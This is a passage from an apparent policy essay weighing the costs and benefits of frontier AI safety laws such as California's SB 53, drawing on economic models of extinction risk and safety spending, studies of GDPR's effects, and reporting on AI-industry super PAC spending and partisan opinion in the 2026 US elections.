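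*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared the change in investment in young European technology companies after the law took effect with the change in the United States over the same months. This removes the influence of anything that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in share prices, but not of events that affected only one. An American investment boom in 2018, for example, could be mistaken for a European slump. The study used two commercial databases of investment deals, covering more than two years before the EU adopted the law and almost a year after enforcement began, according to INFORMS, whose journal later published the study.

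They found a large fall, though its size varies between versions of the study and between measures.

| Reported by | Number of European deals | Average amount per deal | Investment overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* | 17.6% fewer | 39.6% less | 15% less |
| PR Newswire's *Analysis GDPR data regulation hurts EU economic growth* | 26.1% fewer | 33.8% less | – |
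| AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR* | – | – | 36% less |

The 15 per cent comes from a fall of $3.38 million against an average of $23.18 million raised each week in one country and one broad category of technology. All the figures are relative to investment outside Europe. Some of the money may have gone to American companies instead, in which case the world's loss would be smaller than Europe's.

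Two details suggest that the law was a cause. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, in the version published in *Marketing Science*, finds a much smaller effect between 2016 and 2018, after the law passed but before enforcement began. Investment also fell most steeply for companies that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers, the ones a privacy law should affect most. It is unclear whether the effect lasted.

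Other economists studied the law's effects on products and suppliers. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Many apps have hardly any users, so the fall in new apps is probably a greater loss than the removal of existing ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of 2018 both effects had faded overall,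 although they persisted among advertising suppliers.

These studies show that a technology law can have large costs that don't appear in a count of compliance hours. They give good reason for caution about broad laws like Colorado's original AI Act, but they are much weaker evidence about frontier safety rules. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and it harmed new companies most, whereas SB 53 exempts nearly all new companies. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53. It could still suffer if the rules delayed frontier models or made them more expensive, and the GDPR studies can't show how likely that is.

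### Putting a value on a lower risk of death

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on its benefits. For rules that save lives, such as limits on air pollution, American regulators' standard method is to value each death prevented at about $10 million, the "value of a statistical life". This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

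The same arithmetic applies to AI. Cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000. For 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Cutting everyone's risk by one in 100,000 is worth $100 a person, or $34 billion in total.

On the rough estimate above, complying with SB 53 would cost the large developers about $16 million a year in all. At $10 million a life, the law's benefits would cover that cost if it prevented an average of 1.6 deaths a year. It would do that if it removed a yearly chance of about 1 in 6,000 that an accident kills 10,000 people. If compliance cost ten times as much, the law would have to remove a chance of about 1 in 600.

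The broader state laws would need much larger benefits to justify their cost. If they removed a tenth of the output that Penn Wharton forecasts AI will add, the country would lose about $320 billion over ten years, or $32 billion a year. To justify that loss by safety alone, the laws would have to prevent about 3,200 deaths a year, although most of these laws have other aims, such as preventing discrimination.

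### How much risk faster growth is worth

The method becomes unreliable when the stakes are very large, because people can't pay more than they have and they value money differently as they get richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones addresses this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by using a model of economic growth to ask how great a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth.

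In the simpler version, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that an American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's. That is less than the 10 per cent growth, so society should continue. At 2 per cent, the loss rises to 12 per cent, and society should never start. Jones says both probabilities are "completely made up" to illustrate the trade-off, so the important result is how sharply the answer changes between them.

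As people grow richer, the money they spend on safety matters less to them and another year of life is worth more. If AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When it is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become, so they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

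In the richer version, society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces all the risk at that moment. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Coefficient close to 1 | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

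With a coefficient of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal. In the last row, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. A 1-in-4 chance of catastrophe can then be worth taking, because people are weighing one risk of death against another.

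Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a much lower limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume a coefficient of 1.5 and growth of 30 per cent a year, which ought to make AI more attractive than Jones's 10 per cent does. Yet they conclude that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent, about a seventeenth of Jones's 4.9 per cent. Because two careful models of nearly the same question can differ this much, none of the cutoffs should serve as a safety standard.

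Jones also treats the choice as one between adopting AI and giving it up for ever, which legislators seldom face, though he notes that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to cover pauses. He reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had affected the results, and that in the corrected version some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

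### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. The paper begins with a rough calculation. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, that spending 1 per cent more on safety lowers that risk by 0.01 per cent of its level, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180 gives 1.8 per cent, roughly the share of GDP worth spending on safety.

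The full model assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. In the United States this would be nearly $5 trillion a year, and it would lower the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. In this calculation, Jones gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the figure to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

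Since nobody knows the right inputs, he ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from zero to 2 per cent, the removable share of that risk from nothing to everything, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. On average, society should spend 8.1 per cent of GDP. The figure was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

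Jones compares these sums with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3 per cent of people. He grants that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. A more serious weakness is that he has to guess how much risk the spending would remove. Nobody has spent trillions of dollars on making AI safe, and there may not be enough good projects to absorb the money. If spending a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best share of GDP to spend would fall from 15.8 to 7.2 per cent. If it removed a tenth, the best share would be zero.

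The model is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on safety. But it shows that the costs under discussion are small compared with the risks many experts describe. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, almost 20,000 times the estimated cost of SB 53.

### The case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do great harm, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools that find that chatbots harm learning but cannot give them up.

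Waiting has value in this model because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In one example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 per cent, and if it is dangerous, this becomes apparent after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The sectors where harm would be smallest should adopt the new technology first, and the most dangerous should adopt it when society is fairly sure it is safe. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, adoption across all sectors should take about 40 years.

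If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a faster-growing economy loses less of its long-run wealth by starting late. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, companies would switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm it causes. A tax on its use could correct this if regulators set a different rate for each sector, but they rarely know enough to do so. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until it has a safety record. Acemoglu and Lensman see the EU AI Act's special rules for high-risk uses as an example of this approach.

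The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 per cent by doubling an estimate from a survey of AI researchers, and they assumed that half the sectors could not switch back. They also assumed that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn to use AI safely by using it, a few sectors should adopt it early as an experiment. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

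Their argument most strongly supports rules that delay AI where harm would be hard to undo, and rules that help society learn sooner. Incident reports like those SB 53 requires can help society learn without delaying a release. A law that slowed every use of AI equally would also give up the gains in the safe sectors.

### Unknown effects, delayed cures and tiny probabilities

All these calculations depend on how far a given rule lowers the risk, which nobody knows. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan may change what it does, or its lawyers may write the plan to fit what it was already doing, in which case the rule has no benefit to justify its cost. A rule could even raise the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead. Supporters can reply by working out how much a rule must achieve to justify its cost and then asking whether that is plausible. Preventing an average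 of 1.6 deaths a year is a low threshold for a law about catastrophes, and a legislator can accept it without deciding how dangerous AI is. This reply is weaker for an expensive rule, because the required effect is large and somebody has to show how the rule would produce it.

Delay can also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI halved the American death rate, as in Jones's hopeful case, it would save about 1.7 million people a year, or 33,000 a week. A rule that put this off by a week would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by about 1 in 10,000 to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. Opponents of delay can also argue that slowing down could prolong the dangerous period. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes work in which faster technological progress brings protection against the technology's dangers sooner.

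The strength of this objection depends on the rule. SB 53 doesn't require a company to wait before releasing a model, and delaying one company's model doesn't hold up medical research everywhere. Specialised tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need far less computing power than the laws' threshold. Jones also assumes both the halved death rate and the risk of extinction. But anyone who counts speculative deaths from AI should also count speculative cures, and a requirement to hold back every new model for a year would have to prevent enough harm to justify the cures it might delay.

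Finally, critics object that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. If a lobbyist can persuade Congress that a rule cuts everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000, Congress should be willing to spend the $34 billion a year mentioned above, even though no experiment could distinguish 1 in 100,000 from zero. Opponents of a rule can use the same reasoning to argue that a tiny chance of delaying a cure for cancer outweighs any safety benefit.

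Jones's model doesn't depend on this trick. It leaves out the vast numbers of future people who appear in some arguments about extinction, and its baseline risk of 1 per cent is not tiny. With his other assumptions unchanged, society should spend nothing in the model if the risk over the decade is below roughly a quarter to a third of 1 per cent. The objection does hold against anyone who gives a small probability without a reason for it. If someone claims that audits would catch a developer ignoring its own safety plan, investigators can check this, at least in part, by looking at what auditors find. Legislators have no such evidence for a bare claim that a rule cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, and no good way to compare it with the opposite claim.

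## Who pays, who gains and who spends money on it

A rule can be defeated even when its benefits exceed its costs. One reason, which the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with a little at stake. In the earlier example of a rule that costs six companies $20 million a year each, one company could spend $5 million on lobbyists, defeat the rule alone and still be $15 million better off within a year. A citizen whose share of the benefit is $1.50 loses almost nothing by leaving the lobbying to others, and no one will lobby for the rule if all citizens reason this way.

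In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) applies Olson's theory to the AI industry. He predicts what a legislature will do from the weight of the organised groups on each side, not from opinion polls. A group's weight depends on how many votes its employees and suppliers can deliver, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and where its voters live. The AI industry has plenty of money, but frontier developers employ few people, mostly in a few cities. They also lack public sympathy. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

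Callander's main worry is that an industry may grow too powerful to regulate before officials learn what harm its technology does, since they often learn this only by watching people use it. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. The AI industry hasn't become too powerful to regulate yet, since three states have passed frontier safety laws while it was growing fast. But California and New York both weakened their bills before enacting them.

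### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Benefits go to many | Benefits go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics, such as Social Security: public opinion matters most | Client politics, such as a tariff: the payers hardly notice |
| **A few people pay** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as pollution limits: someone has to rouse the public | Interest-group politics, such as labour law: two organised sides fight |

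Frontier safety laws look like entrepreneurial politics. A handful of companies pay, everyone gains a little, and the laws exist largely because individual legislators, such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, championed them. A federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would be closer to client politics, although its supporters would reply that everyone gains from cheaper AI.

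The full list of people with something at stake is longer than "developers" and "the public".

| Group | What it could lose from frontier safety rules | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | Staff time, fees, later releases | Rivals have to do the same safety work |
| Smaller developers | The same fixed costs, once they cross a threshold | An advantage over larger rivals while they stay below it |
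| Venture investors | Value across many start-ups, if rules spread or models get dearer | Little directly |
| Chip makers | Sales, if rules slow large training runs or restrict exports | Little directly |
| Firms that use AI | Earlier access to new models | Better information about what they are buying |
| Auditors and evaluators | Nothing | Customers whom the law obliges to hire them |
| The public | Earlier or cheaper products | A lower chance of catastrophe |

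Auditors gain the most relative to their numbers. If a yearly audit of the kind Illinois requires cost $1 million, eight developers would pay auditors $8 million a year, and the firms sharing that money would have good reason to defend the requirement and ask for more. Some developers also gain when their rivals have to comply. With organised groups on both sides, the issue begins to resemble interest-group politics.

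### Why the industry is divided

Suppose a safety law requires $2 million of work a year, and one developer already does $1.8 million of it voluntarily. The law adds $200,000 a year to that developer's costs and $2 million to those of a rival that does none of the work.

Delay can matter more than the direct cost of compliance. If a careful developer tests each new model for two weeks longer than its rivals do, and the model would earn $5.5 million a day, the developer postpones $77 million of sales each time and may lose some of them for good. A law that made every developer run the same tests would remove this disadvantage. Anthropic, which has published safety frameworks since 2023, could therefore support SB 53 both on principle and for commercial reasons, and critics stress the commercial ones.

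SB 53 exempts most start-ups, but broader laws on the use of AI may cover the ones that venture investors fund. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the cost of California's privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules at nearly $16,000 a year per small business, which would come to nearly $4.8 million a year across a portfolio of 300 such companies. An investor who expects one kind of AI law to lead to another has reason to oppose all of them, including SB 53.

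Callander would welcome the division. He suggests that legislators shape the industry so that its parts compete in politics as well as in the market. No single bloc could then overwhelm the legislature, and companies lobbying against each other would reveal what they know about the technology. He also warns that the first companies to gain political influence may lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods and keep out newcomers with better ones.

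### When a weak rule lowers safety

Legislators must also choose which companies a rule applies to, and a poor choice can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game between two companies. A "generalist" develops a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

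The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one company or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how safe to make its model and pays for that. The specialist can add more safety at its own expense or walk away, in which case neither company earns anything. Finally, the product goes on sale and earns more if it is safer.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally, the equations give these results:

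| Minimum safety level | Safety the generalist provides | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist will supply all of it. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product ends up at 0.49, less safe than it would have been without the rule.

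In this example, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by almost a quarter at worst. Below 0.375 the generalist does better to carry on as before, and above 0.5 the product has to be safer than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the game, some minimum will lower safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

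A high safety minimum for the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the generalist takes all the profit. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and each earns a third more than it did without a rule. They could not reach this result by private agreement, because once the generalist has paid for its part, the specialist earns the most by adding only 0.25. The law can enforce the bargain, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. However, if the generalist must provide half of the required safety, both companies earn less than they would without a rule once the final minimum exceeds 1.5, and they abandon the product if it exceeds 2.

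The model gives a reason to be wary of rules that cover only the use of AI, which many opponents of frontier safety laws prefer. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice. It assumes that customers pay for safety and that nobody breaks the rules, and it leaves out harm to people who never bought the product, which is the main concern with catastrophic risk. The model also fits SB 53 only loosely, because the law sets no minimum level of safety.

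### Three retreats

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Start-up founders and some academics feared that developers would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, if courts could hold developers responsible for how other people used the models. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

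Before the final vote on the bill, legislators removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, the criminal penalties for lying to it, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before they had caused or threatened harm. Anthropic had asked for similar changes, and afterwards wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom still vetoed it, arguing that a law based on a model's size would miss smaller models in risky settings and give the public a false sense of security.

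That objection also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later even though it uses the same computing threshold. By then Wiener had dropped most of the provisions that companies had opposed. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered to Newsom at least as much as the threshold did, though a year of further study and a report from experts he had appointed may also have changed his mind.

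Colorado's 2024 act met resistance from a much wider group. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies, investors and employers complained that the duty of reasonable care was vague and that the required risk programmes and impact assessments would burden small firms. Consumer groups and unions wanted to keep protections for people denied jobs or loans by software. In August 2025, talks broke down over how to divide liability between a system's developer and the business using it, and legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. That December, President Trump singled it out in an executive order against state AI laws. Legislators replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, with the lighter law based on notice.

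Companies in Europe have gained a delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in parts of the act, saying that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Digital-rights and consumer groups called the wider package of changes a retreat from existing protections. The EU has now moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

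The same open letter asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but those took effect on time in August 2025. Callander's list offers one explanation. Rules on hiring or lending affect employers and banks in every constituency, so opponents of those rules can deliver votes as well as money. Frontier rules affect only a few companies, and in Europe's case most of them are American. SB 1047 shows that a few companies can still win if they persuade start-ups and academics that they will suffer too.

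### The money in the 2026 elections

In 2026 the division within the industry became a contest between two networks of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants a light federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

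Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on campaign-finance filings, shows that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million between them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. On the other side, Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.2 million from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. Scripps News puts the company's contribution higher, at half of the $80 million the nonprofit says it has raised. HR NEWS (2026) reports that Anthropic gave on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

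NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. That is more than three times the $16 million a year that SB 53 might cost all the large developers together, on the rough estimate given earlier. The largest donors run an investment firm, which SB 53 doesn't regulate. The cost of complying with laws like SB 53 can't explain this much spending. The donors are probably concerned about delay, liability, the broader state laws and possible future rules.

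The reported totals can be only partly verified. Super PACs must report their "independent expenditures", mainly advertising for or against federal candidates, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures in FEC-based trackers | $37.3 million | About $26 million |
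| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

The $26 million total combines figures from two trackers. Citation Needed counted $23.3 million for Public First shortly before the election, including $16 million from its Democratic arm. By December 1 that arm's total had risen to $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026).

The filings therefore confirm about two-thirds of Leading the Future's reported spending and two-fifths of Public First's. Some of the rest probably went to things these FEC reports leave out, such as staff, state elections and ads about issues instead of candidates. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's governor's race. But nobody has published a full reconciliation, and Public First's own count has not been fully verified.

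Announced fundraising totals are less reliable than federal filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to HR NEWS. Its FEC filing for that year listed $50.3 million in receipts and $11 million in payments (Leading the Future, 2026). Pledges and gifts to its nonprofit arm may account for the difference between the two fundraising totals. The filings don't show everything about spending, either. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two super PACs in Leading the Future's network routed payments through shell companies to hide what they were buying.

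The spending figures for the most expensive contest are well supported. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) records that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, and the filings show that Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for his side because it counts every super PAC that favours AI safety.

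Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35 per cent to 39. It is hard to say whether the $8 million decided the result. HR NEWS reports that Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting him. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. Lasher said after his victory that he would not take his cues from either company.

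### What the win rates leave out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent. These win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because they depend on which candidates each group picked. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance. It should expect about 41 wins out of 48 even if its money has no effect.

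NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. According to an analysis of FEC records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, also describes both networks as largely withdrawing from general elections.

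Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. Its network spent $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. These losses don't show that AI money hurt the candidates, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and many Republicans without such support also lost.

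A late burst of advertising can matter even in a safe seat, because the primary often decides who holds the seat and few people vote in primaries. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary and helps lead her party's work on AI in the House. To measure the effect of such spending, researchers would have to compare candidates with and without it who had similar chances beforehand, and nobody appears to have done this for 2026.

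Donors may also want access more than victory, but the candidates they support may still oppose their positions. In Florida, the Public First and Leading the Future networks both supported Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First's advertisements praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Donalds won, and came out in favour of state rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose.

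### Spending as a threat

The money may have its most important effect on legislators whom neither side ever attacks. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers out of taking up AI safety at all. Citation Needed reports that virtually all of the $8.2 million the network spent against candidates went against Bores, which is consistent with a plan to make an example of someone.

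A small risk can deter a legislator. Suppose a congresswoman thinks sponsoring a safety bill creates a 10 per cent chance of an $8 million campaign against her, and that such a campaign would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then reduce that chance by two points on average. If she cares only mildly about AI, she may leave the bill to someone else. Her decision won't appear in any election result, so deterrence is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate.

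The evidence from 2026 suggests the threat was weaker than its designers hoped. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First's parent raised $20 million in the ten days around the Bores primary, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's original AI Act, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and later won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue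 more than the industry's money.

But the industry doesn't need a majority to stop a federal safety law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as well as a majority in the House and the president's signature, so a determined group can often block or weaken a bill by winning over a few members. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes after the election, but a law overriding the states, which his side wants, would ordinarily need 60 votes too. If each network can block the other's bill, the state laws stay in force, which suits Public First better than Leading the Future.

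## Whether the public is divided by party

A federal safety law usually needs votes from both parties, and those votes are harder to get when an issue divides the parties' supporters. Commentators already describe AI as polarised, but they use the word to mean four different things.

Polarisation, in the strict sense, means that supporters of the two parties move apart in opinion. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans want stricter rules, opinion has polarised only if the gap used to be smaller than 20 points. Polarisation can also mean growing hostility between the two parties' supporters, whatever they think about policy. Some commentators use the word when voters trust one party more on an issue, although this can happen even when voters agree on the goal, as almost all do on low inflation. Others use it when an issue becomes more salient, meaning that it matters more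 to voters when they choose a candidate. AI could become far more salient without dividing voters if Democrats and Republicans grew worried together.

### How party cues could divide people who share a worry

Few voters have read SB 53 or could say what a frontier model is. On unfamiliar subjects, people often rely on party cues, which are signals from party leaders about which position their side takes. If a Republican president attacks safety rules and Democratic leaders defend them, a Republican who mildly favoured the rules may come to see them as a Democratic project and turn against them. Republican politicians then have less reason to compromise, and they give even clearer cues in their next statements.

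The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong the effect can be in an experiment published in 2003. He gave American students a description of either a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party in Congress supported it. Students who weren't told judged the plan by its contents, but those who were told mostly followed their party, so liberals accepted a strict plan and conservatives a generous one. In 2011, however, the political scientist John Bullock found that people who read a fuller description of a policy relied on its content at least as much as on the party cue. Party cues should therefore have the most influence on policies voters know least about, and most voters know little about frontier safety rules.

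Some AI safety advocates fear that AI regulation will become as partisan as gun control. Until the 1970s, Americans mostly discussed gun laws as a way of preventing crime. After 1977 the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, gun policy became part of party identity, and states' gun laws moved towards opposite extremes. If one party came to oppose AI safety measures in the same way, it could undo them each time it won power. But large majorities in both parties still support some gun laws, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders, so parties can agree on some measures even when an issue bitterly divides them.

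The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a different forecast in *Seductive Salience*. He expects that once AI matters to many voters, their other grievances will shape the politics of AI. Voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and politicians will use AI to support arguments they already make. Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, now wants a pause in AI development, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has extended his attacks on big technology companies to AI developers. If Leicht is right, support for a safety rule would depend more on the state of the economy than on how dangerous AI is.

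Leicht would like experts, companies and legislators to settle frontier safety policy quietly, because he thinks a clumsy rule could be worse than none. He admits that this would delay the public's say. Advocates of regulation object that companies will not compromise until voters force them to, and he concedes that their position is rational if the industry opposes every compromise.

The two forecasts imply different poll results. If voters are following party cues, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views on safety rules should widen. If Leicht is right, opinion should change most on issues that affect daily life, such as jobs and electricity bills.

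### What each party's supporters want

In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. Finding out whether the two groups have moved apart since then requires repeating a question, preferably to the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that did this, with 1,330 American adults interviewed in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 who took part both times.

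| Share who said that | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer | Gap, spring to summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24 to 22 points |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7 to 5 points |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18 to 15 points |

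Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on all three questions. The gaps between them narrowed slightly, but this means little because the margin of error for a change in the gap on regulation is, by a rough calculation, about ten points. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large split in the first half of 2026, but it could have missed a modest one. It also ended on July 19, two months before President Trump's angriest attacks on people who warn about AI.

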